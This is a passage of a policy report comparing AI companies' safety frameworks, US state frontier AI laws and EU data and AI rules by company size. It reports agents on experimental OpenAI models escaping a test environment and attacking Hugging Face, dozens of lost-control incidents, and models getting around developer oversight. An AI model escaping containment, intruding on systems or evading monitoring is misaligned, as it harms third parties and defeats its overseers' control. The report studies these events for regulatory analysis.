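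Zhu is the only human who coded the changes. He used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round and for later checks. Those checks were often inconsistent on whether a vague mention counted as an announcement, but much more consistent on which changes were material and whether a commitment had become weaker. The 75% is therefore more reliable than the 64%, but independent human coders still need to confirm both.

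Lack of resources cannot explain why AI companies fail to announce changes to their safety frameworks clearly. Ordinary software can mark every difference between two versions of a document, and Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for its largest revision, version 3.0, which contained 86 material changes, and it did not clearly announce 58 of them. Microsoft did not clearly announce 86% of the changes in its revision, compared with 71% at Naver, a much smaller South Korean company. Both percentages come from small samples of fewer than 25 changes, but they provide no evidence that richer companies keep better public records. xAI promised in Seoul to explain changes of approach publicly, but then gave no account of its revisions.

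### Why companies weakened their promises to pause

Stopping work on a dangerous model is probably the most expensive step a safety framework can require. Anthropic had committed to pause, alone if necessary, when it could not make a model safe enough. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its framework replaced this with a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. According to the experts who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has weakened its own.

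Where the companies give a reason, they cite competition. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to rivals, and the danger may arrive anyway when a rival builds a similar model. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. But according to the institute's report, all three made their support conditional on several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify.

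Suppose a six-month pause costs a company $5 billion if its rivals carry on and $1 billion if they stop too, and breaking a promise to pause costs it $2 billion in lost trust. The company will keep the promise only if its rivals also stop. Extra money or safety staff would not change that, because the company already knows how to pause. The company would keep its promise if a rule bound all its rivals to pause too, reducing the cost of pausing to $1 billion, or if breaking the promise carried a penalty of more than $3 billion on top of the lost trust.

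The experts who graded the companies think the conditional promises invite a race to the bottom, in which each company points to another's lower standards. One of them judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. But if Anthropic would never have paused alone, its old promise gave false reassurance, and the new text is more honest. The documents do not show what the company would have done under the old wording, so they cannot settle which view is right.

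The four companies that weakened their pause commitments also had the highest grades in the index. They had the staff to test their models and the money to survive a delay, so their decisions to weaken the commitments are strong evidence that capacity does not guarantee willingness. This does not show that poorer companies are more likely to keep their commitments, because Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published no framework and so had no published pause commitment to weaken.

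## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. All three laws put heavier duties on richer developers, so legislators had to decide in advance how much a company of a given size could manage.

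### Who falls under the laws

The states share two definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California text, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts too, so a company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune it exceeds the threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company above that threshold therefore cannot avoid it by moving its model into a small subsidiary.

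The revenue threshold is a proxy for capacity. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, so that the higher tier keeps covering "well-resourced" developers. But revenue is a rough measure of resources. A start-up that has raised $2 billion and sold nothing can easily pay for lawyers and safety tests, yet it belongs to the lower tier.

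The table lists the main duties and the month each begins. The New York column is based on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the original text of the RAISE Act, and the Illinois column on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
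| Basic transparency report with each new model | Every frontier developer | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | January 2026, within 15 days | January 2027, within 72 hours | January 2027, within 72 hours |
| Published safety framework, reviewed yearly | Large only | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Summary of risks from internal use, normally quarterly | Large only | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
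| Ownership statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Large only | None | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Yearly outside audit | Large only | None | None | January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | Large only | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

The basic transparency report covers little more than the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A small company could probably write one in an afternoon. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only cases where the model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or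 cyberattacks without human oversight, or escapes human control.

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects model weights and uses outside assessors, among other subjects. The developer must then follow the framework. Breaking one of these commitments used to damage only a company's reputation, but now the company can also be fined.

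Only large frontier developers face the civil penalties, even for duties that apply to all frontier developers. In the simple model of compliance, *S* is therefore close to zero for a small company that skips its transparency report. California's Attorney General might still sue such a company under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices, but the penalty is $2,500 per violation.

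### How New York came to use revenue

New York's legislature first chose a different measure of size. The bill it passed in June 2025 applied to models that both took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

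The main reason for the change seems to have been consistency with California. According to a summary on JD Supra, the governor and legislative leaders used California's law as their framework. Developers active in both states now have to work out their status only once, which reduces their compliance work but doesn't show that revenue measures capacity better than spending does.

Two hypothetical companies show the effect of the change. A start-up that earns $20 million a year and spends $150 million on computing power for one model would have faced the full set of duties under the old test, but faces only the basic ones under the new test. An established software company earns $10 billion a year and uses cheaper chips to train a model with more than 10^26 operations for $60 million. It would not have been covered before, but is now in the top tier.

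Revenue is a better measure of a company's ability to pay for compliance than spending on a model, though spending is more closely tied to the source of the danger. Falling chip prices also do not move a company across a revenue threshold. But the start-up had $150 million for computing power, so it could presumably have afforded a safety framework too.

MultiState notes that the final New York law also omits the outside audit and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and sets lower fines than the original proposal. The final law added an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and charge large developers for its costs. Those charges give New York's regulator a budget that does not depend on yearly decisions by the legislature, something New York City's bias audit law never provided.

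### What three developers owe

Suppose company A earns $20 billion a year and trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. Every requirement in the table applies to it. If it releases four models a year, it must publish four full transparency reports, review its framework, and send each state a summary of internal risks every quarter. From 2028 it must also pay for an audit. None of this would strain its budget, and neither would the maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, which is about 26 minutes of its revenue. The fine alone would not give the company a reason to delay a profitable release by a month, even if following its framework required the delay.

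Company B has 40 employees and revenue of $40 million, and trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It must publish the basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and in California and Illinois it must not punish safety staff who report dangers. But it does not have to test its model for dangerous capabilities or write down what it would do if it found any.

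Company C is the same size as B. It uses better data and training methods to match B's model, including on dangerous tasks, with only 6 × 10^25 operations. It has no obligations under any of the three laws.

Company C is a plausible case. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) noted that few models had exceeded 10^26 operations by late 2025, and that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below that threshold despite their safety weaknesses.

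These laws therefore cannot show whether small developers can manage safety. Company B could comply perfectly with duties that take an afternoon and still be unable to run a test for biological risks. There are also too few companies near the $500 million line for the kind of comparison that economists made among small listed companies under Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Models that stay inside the company

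A developer may use a model for months before releasing it, for example to write software or to help build the next model. The transparency report does not cover this period because it is required only at deployment, when the developer makes the model available to outsiders. All three laws try to fill this gap by regulating internal use. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of those risks.

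The developer has a good deal of control over this report. It is normally due every three months, but in California the developer can set another reasonable schedule by writing to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while in New York the regulator must agree to the change. The report only has to summarise assessments the developer has made, so a developer that examines its internal models less closely has less to report. The developer also writes the framework that is supposed to prevent this.

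Company B earns too little to count as a large developer, so it does not have to provide such a summary, even if it lets its model run unsupervised on its own network.

### California's first year

SB 53's duties began on 1 January 2026. Early that year, the Office of Emergency Services still had not released its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

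Large American developers published frameworks, including all five in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, but most had done so before the law required it. The legislature wrote that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice. By the standard Downs and colleagues apply to treaties, a duty to publish is shallow when most of the developers it covers already do so.

SB 53 makes no one responsible for judging how good the published frameworks are. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A published framework can mean little, since xAI had one and still got an F in the institute's index.

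*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, defends the basic approach. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report also describes basic choices California has yet to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how to sort information about incidents. Without an agreed level of detail, it is hard to treat a vague framework as a breach of the law.

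It is also hard to tell why a company has not published a framework. Alibaba earns far more than $500 million and had published none when the institute graded it. It may be breaking the law, or it may have trained no model with more than 10^26 operations, and outsiders know much less than the company does about its training compute. From 2027, New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large developers that have filed ownership statements. These lists would at least show which companies accept that the law covers them.

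The public also does not know how many incidents developers reported. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish annual anonymised summaries until January 2027, and individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known incident of the year occurred in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an intrusion that lasted about two and a half days, which OpenAI says it learned of only from Hugging Face. Yet the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue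 AI hacks*.

The definition of a critical safety incident may explain why. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which for property means more than $1 billion in damage. The intruders reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face, which is serious but far below that threshold. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also trigger a report, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

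On 16 November the Attorney General sued OpenAI, but the complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance law, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and ignored warning signs. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so it would need to prove 400 violations by one of them to match a single maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53.

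OpenAI told NPR that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), which carries the NPR story, reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems breaking into places they should not have. So even the richest developers may not yet know how to contain such agents reliably. But OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The company had people who knew what to do, so this failure looks more like one of priorities than of capacity.

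Poor monitoring also weakens the reporting duty. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a company that watches its agents less closely will discover and report fewer incidents. In New York and Illinois, the period starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting by leaving an inquiry unfinished, but one that monitors less will still have less to report. After the attack, OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing such incidents, and according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, it said it would err on the side of transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain. This promise goes further than the law, but it is again voluntary.

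### Three rich companies and one duty to describe training data

Developers' responses to another California law, AB 2013, give a clearer comparison of their willingness to comply. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, regardless of revenue. Anthropic published a detailed summary, OpenAI published a brief one, and xAI sued the state.

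All three companies could afford to describe their data, and a lawsuit costs more than publishing a summary. The difference between Anthropic and xAI must therefore come mostly from willingness, especially from how much each thought disclosure would help its competitors. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI may owe more to the law's design, because a duty to publish a high-level summary can be met with a long document or a short one, and a company that dislikes disclosure will choose the short one. The same duty could be difficult for a small developer that has poor records of its data, but these three cases provide no evidence about that.

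### What an outside audit needs

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describe any material departures from it and assess the company's internal controls. Because the audit measures compliance rather than danger, a company that carefully follows an undemanding framework should pass.

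The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. These terms are enough for an auditor checking only whether the company reviewed its framework on time. If the framework promises to test each model for help with biological weapons, the auditor needs the raw test results and perhaps the model itself, which the act does not mention. An auditor who suspects cheating may need still more, because Goyal and colleagues found that seeing a model's internals was decisive for detecting a developer that submits false answers.

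Repeating some of the tests doesn't take much computing power. If the auditor reran 400 tasks with 20 attempts at each, and each attempt cost $10, the bill would be $80,000. Any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations could pay that.

Staff and fees are a bigger obstacle. If the audit occupies six of the developer's employees for a month, a company of 3,000 loses 0.2% of its workforce for that time, and company B loses 15%. An audit fee of $3 million would be 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line and 7.5% for company B. These figures are invented, since no frontier developer has yet been through an Illinois audit. Company B might find the data hardest to supply, because an auditor can only check test results, monitoring logs and records of decisions if the company has run the tests and kept the records.

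So a smaller developer could probably provide the access and the computing power, but would struggle with the records and the staff time. Illinois avoids the problem by requiring audits only from large developers.

The supply of auditors may limit these laws more than the capacity of the companies does. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the requirement. Illinois allows much less time, roughly a year and a half according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

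Independence is also a concern, because the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor can still want to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). In November 2026, a panel of experts advising California's governor recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

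### Regulating companies or models

The state laws combine a threshold for models (10^26) with one for companies ($500 million). In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for basing regulation mainly on the company. In their view, much of the danger comes from how a developer behaves across all its work, including how well it guards its weights and how it uses unreleased models. A rule for a single finished model would not cover this conduct. They also argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, and that a trigger based on a company's spending on AI research would cover the leading developers while sparing start-ups and universities.

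The attack on Hugging Face fits this argument well, because the agents ran on experimental models and California alleges failures in the company's monitoring and test environments. A company-wide duty to control internal experiments would apply whichever model was involved.

However, a dangerous capability is just as dangerous in a poor company's model. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024, he wrote that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous" than large ones, as the Kiowa County Press reports. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar criticism of the bill, that a fixed threshold could eventually cover routine development while missing smaller, more efficiently trained models. The findings in SB 53 acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.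 A revenue threshold makes this problem worse, because company B would stay in the lower tier no matter how capable its model became.

Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, accepts training compute as a workable proxy but wants definitions that focus on capability and change with the technology. However, a developer can learn whether its model has a dangerous capability only by testing it, which small developers may be unable to do. Such a test would also come too late for SB 53, which directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them.

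Testing every developer is worthwhile only if it prevents more expected damage than it costs. Suppose 200 small developers each spend $100,000 on a screening test, and the tests find three dangerous models. That is $20 million in total, or about $6.7 million for each dangerous model. If each of the three had a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and finding it removed that chance, the expected saving would be $10 million a model, which is more than the tests cost. If the chance were 0.5%, the saving would be only $5 million a model, which is less. Nobody knows the real probability, and most of the cost would fall on the 197 companies whose models were harmless.

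California may soon face this choice. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces the panel's proposal that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, instead argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

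A detailed rule can help small developers. Fairman and Yapp found that small British food businesses coped better with direct instructions than with plans they had to write themselves. A standard test with a clear pass mark would likewise spare company B from designing its own. But someone in government would have to know what the test should be and keep it up to date.

Small companies would also need help to run the tests. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster with expert staff, but only if the legislature funds it. The panel suggests paying for it with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. Large developers would probably pay most of those fees, so they would in effect be funding capacity for small companies.

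## Data protection and AI law in the European Union

Since 25 May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied nearly the same duties to every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the organisation is based. It has no revenue threshold like the one in the American state laws, which reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The GDPR's main allowance for smaller organisations exempts those with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping. The exemption does not cover regular data handling, so a small shop that keeps a customer list gains little from it.

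*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) sets out the main duties under the GDPR. Personal data means any information that relates to an individual, including the identifiers that websites store in cookies. People may see, correct, delete and transfer their data. A firm must review how it uses data, encrypt what it holds and report a breach within 72 hours, and it should have a data protection officer. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher, so a firm with €2 million in yearly revenue could be fined ten times that amount. But most of the 1,279 published fines up to September 2022 were for €10,000 or less, and the seven largest went to Amazon, Meta and Google.

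### Profits, apps and web vendors

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), an early estimate of the GDPR's cost to firms, compared how firms' performance changed after the regulation took effect in 2018, according to how much their industries sold to EU consumers. At exposed firms, profits fell by 8% and sales by 2%. Large technology companies were almost unaffected, while small ones lost nearly twice the average share of their profits.

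The published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), makes much more cautious claims. It followed 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries outside the EU and found no significant effect across all industries. Among technology firms, greater exposure to EU consumers was associated with 2.1% lower profits and no change in sales. The loss appeared in 2017, when firms were preparing to comply, and was no longer statistically significant from 2019, although the sample had also shrunk by then. One-off expenses rose but ordinary operating costs did not, which is consistent with a large one-time purchase of new computer systems. However, wage bills also rose, and those costs may recur.

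To compare firms by size, Frey and Presidente added EU firms and divided the sample at each country's average size. When they measured size by sales, small and large firms did equally badly. When they used employees, the loss was about two percentage points greater at small firms, and when they used total assets, only small firms had a clear loss. They warn that their data contain too few small firms to support a definite conclusion. A five-person start-up without a patent would not be in the sample.

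Tiny products are easier to observe in app stores. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but the number rose to 600,000 around the time the GDPR took effect. The number of available apps fell from 2.8 million by almost a third within a year, and releases of new apps fell by 47%.

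The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3% of usage. The new apps that were never released may matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, so developers apparently could not tell in advance which of their ideas would succeed.

Janßen and colleagues did not sort developers by size, and a little-used app can belong to a large company. But they also surveyed 650 German developers. Of these, 85% complained of administrative burdens, and 36% said they did not know the regulation's details well enough. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had given up.

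The main weakness of the study by Janßen and colleagues is that it has no comparison group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps from six other countries, including India and Japan. The GDPR may have affected developers worldwide, or something else may have caused the disappearances. CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper from the French data protection authority, attributes the result to Google's actions in its store. Janßen and colleagues point out that Google's known purges came well before or well after May 2018, and that new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. The Apple figures make it hard to attribute the fall in new apps to Google, but they don't cover disappearances, so CNIL's objection is stronger for those.

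A law can also hurt small firms through their customers. Websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video, and usually share visitors' data with them. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites had cut their use of vendors by 15%, and the vendor market had become 17% more concentrated.

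Suppose websites have 100 links to vendors, 60 of them to one large vendor. If websites drop 15 links, only three of them to the large vendor, its share rises from 60% to 67% even though it has lost customers. Google and Facebook gained share in this way. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have kept large vendors because these vendors offered a better product or seemed legally safer. If so, a small vendor could have complied fully and still lost business.

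By the end of 2018, both figures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where websites still had 6% fewer links and the market was still 6% more concentrated. Weak enforcement may be one reason. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said they lacked staff, money or technology. By December, website owners who had feared a fine in May may have stopped worrying about one.

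### Whether privacy improved

These studies mostly measure costs, closures and market shares. None compares how well large and small firms obeyed the rules, and their evidence on privacy is thin. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a phone's location, fell from about 50% to 44%, but it had already been falling. The cut in links to web vendors reduced data sharing, but only for a few months.

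Johnson's review contains stronger evidence of a benefit. In the GDPR's second year, EU firms stored 26% less data on Microsoft's cloud service, and did 15% less computing, than they would have if they had followed the American trend. Firms that keep less data have less that can be stolen. But yearly surveys of Norwegian students from 2018 to 2020 found no increase in privacy awareness or sense of control. In *Unlocking growth*, a review published by a law firm, Decarolis and Firullo conclude that the GDPR raised formal standards at an uneven cost, and that the higher standards only partly became real gains for users.

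CNIL also defends the GDPR more broadly, arguing that researchers have concentrated on advertising and technology, where costs are highest, and have hardly tried to measure benefits. It adds that most of the costs were one-off. These points are fair. Its claim that a country cannot have both high compliance costs and weak enforcement is less convincing. Both would exist if 40 firms in 100 spent heavily to comply and the other 60 ignored the law. CNIL concedes that large companies find it easier to meet the regulation's objectives, and because it enforces the GDPR, it has little reason to exaggerate that problem.

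So it is fairly clear that the GDPR weighed more on small firms, but nobody has shown that small firms complied less.

### What the AI Act asks of developers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets duties mainly according to how dangerous a product is and makes concessions to small companies. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act covers developers inside and outside the EU.

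Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model could pose risks on a large scale. The developer of such a model must also test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

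That threshold is a tenth of the American one and applies regardless of a company's revenue. Based on O'Keefe and Frazier's figure for 10^26 operations, scaled down, a training run of that size would have cost about $10 million in 2023, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The hypothetical companies B and C, which had few or no duties under the American state laws, would both have the full set of duties if they offered their models in Europe.

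Separate rules cover high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI inside products such as medical devices. According to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, developers of these systems need a risk management system, a quality management system, technical documents, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy tests and a formal assessment of whether the system complies with the law. For most standalone systems, developers do this assessment themselves. Unlike New York City's bias audit law, the AI Act puts most of the work on developers, who at least have the data.

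Small and medium-sized enterprises, broadly those with fewer than 250 employees and up to €50 million in turnover, get several kinds of help:

- **Simpler documents.** They may use a short form for technical documentation, which outside assessors have to accept.
- **Test environments.** They get priority, and normally free, access to regulatory sandboxes, where a company tries out a system under a regulator's supervision.
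- **Advice.** Authorities must offer them guidance and training, and outside assessors must take their size into account when setting fees.
- **Lower fines.** For most breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company it is whichever is lower.

The last concession lowers the maximum fine for a company with €10 million in turnover from €15 million to €300,000, but the original act gave no such reduction to developers of general-purpose models.

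### Who signed the Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all of these developers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those with models in the top tier.

By August 2025 about 25 companies had signed the code in full. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Mistral, Cohere, the German developer Aleph Alpha and several very small start-ups. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and called the copyright provisions over-reach. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. No large Chinese developer had signed.

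Meta did not refuse to sign the code for lack of resources. It is one of the richest companies in the world, and its stated objections concerned the code's content. Wealth may even make refusal easier, because a company that does not sign must still obey the act and prove its compliance some other way, which takes more legal work. The code gives small developers a ready-made way to show compliance.

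The small signatories are weaker evidence that poor companies can carry out demanding promises, because most of them probably have no model above 10^25 operations and so the hardest chapter requires nothing of them. Mistral is a more interesting case because it signed the code but had published no safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in 2026. The public cannot tell whether Mistral breached the code, since companies must send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office but generally don't have to publish the full text.

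### Where the 17% and the €400,000 come from

Two estimates of the AI Act's cost appear often, and Marino and Lane (2026) repeat both in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*. They credit Laurer and colleagues (2021) with the estimate that compliance could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost, and Koh and colleagues (2024) with a figure of up to €400,000 for some types of system.

The 17% figure comes from a study the Commission ordered for its first draft of the act in 2021. Laurer and other researchers priced five kinds of work for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop.

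| Work | Cost (€) |
|---|---|
| Data quality | 2,763 |
| Documents and records | 4,390 |
| Information for users | 3,627 |
| Human oversight | 7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 10,733 |
| Total | 29,277 |

The total is 17.2% of €170,000. It assumes that the developer would otherwise have done none of this work, although a careful developer would already test its system for accuracy. Laurer and colleagues later stressed that 17% was a maximum and applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority.

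The €400,000 figure seems to come from the same study, through a think tank that opposed the draft. The study estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance comes to about €400,000. A maker of medical devices, which needs a quality system anyway, would pay far less.

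The two costs affect small companies differently. A company pays the €29,277 for each system, so one with ten systems pays it ten times. The €400,000 quality system is a fixed cost for the whole company, so it comes to €40,000 per product for a company with ten products and the full €400,000 for a start-up with one. Both numbers are forecasts about a draft, and they could be too high or, like the forecast for American meat plants, far too low.

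Lower fines make this harder to judge. In the simple model of compliance, if the company with €10 million in turnover has a 0.6 chance of success and the chance of detection is 0.2, a maximum fine of €300,000 makes complying worth up to €36,000 to the company. That is more than the €29,277 but less than the €400,000. If the company is worth €5 million and a full-sized fine could take all of it, complying is worth up to €600,000, which is more than either amount. The lower fines protect small companies from ruin but also weaken their reason to comply. Customers may restore some of that reason if they refuse to buy a high-risk system without proof that it conforms.

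### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Few developers of high-risk systems have had to make that choice yet. *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), from ACT, a trade group for small developers, reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

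Standards bodies and national governments also needed more time. A main reason the Commission proposed the delay in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) was that technical standards were late and some countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the act. A standard turns a broad duty, such as "appropriate accuracy", into steps that a developer can follow. Without one, each developer has to interpret the law itself, which is easier for a large company with its own lawyers. But large companies get the same extra time, so the delay narrows the gap between large and small developers only if the standards arrive before the duties take effect.

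The Omnibus also extended much of the help for small companies to "small mid-caps", which according to ACT have up to 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the help as simpler documentation, more proportionate quality management, priority in sandboxes and lower maximum fines. For a company with €100 million in turnover, the maximum fine for most breaches falls from €15 million to €3 million. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that growing companies used to lose support as soon as they passed the old limits. This could have encouraged companies to stay small, as the audit threshold did under Sarbanes-Oxley. The higher limits move that problem to larger companies, which are better able to cope with it.

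This may disadvantage the smallest companies. If 20 small companies want a sandbox's 20 places, ten mid-caps with equal priority will take some of those places. A European Parliament report (2026) warns that support for mid-caps should not give them disproportionate advantages over smaller firms.

Lewis Silkin points out that the main duties (managing risks, documenting systems and assessing conformity) are unchanged and take a long time to prepare for. For a start-up with one product, the most useful change may be the lighter quality management requirements, because quality management was the largest fixed cost in the 2021 study. The savings will depend on what regulators accept as proportionate.

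The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's powers. Four months is too short to tell whether the office treats small and large developers differently.

The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. *GDPR Omnibus*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, objects that these would narrow people's rights and leave the administrative steps in place. The objection is based partly on a survey of people who do compliance work. PPC Land's *GDPR pros want less paperwork, not fewer rights* reports 510 valid responses, half from organisations with at least 500 employees. The survey is therefore a poor guide to what small firms need, though they would presumably like less paperwork too.

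### Whether AI could do the work

O'Keefe and Frazier propose another way to make compliance affordable, which is to let AI do it. They expect AI agents to test models, file reports, follow changes in the law, turn those changes into company procedures and train staff. But an agent cannot guard a data centre, replace human testers where the law requires them, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a release. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore disagree with the law professor Paul Ohm, who expects the cost of most compliance to fall almost to zero.

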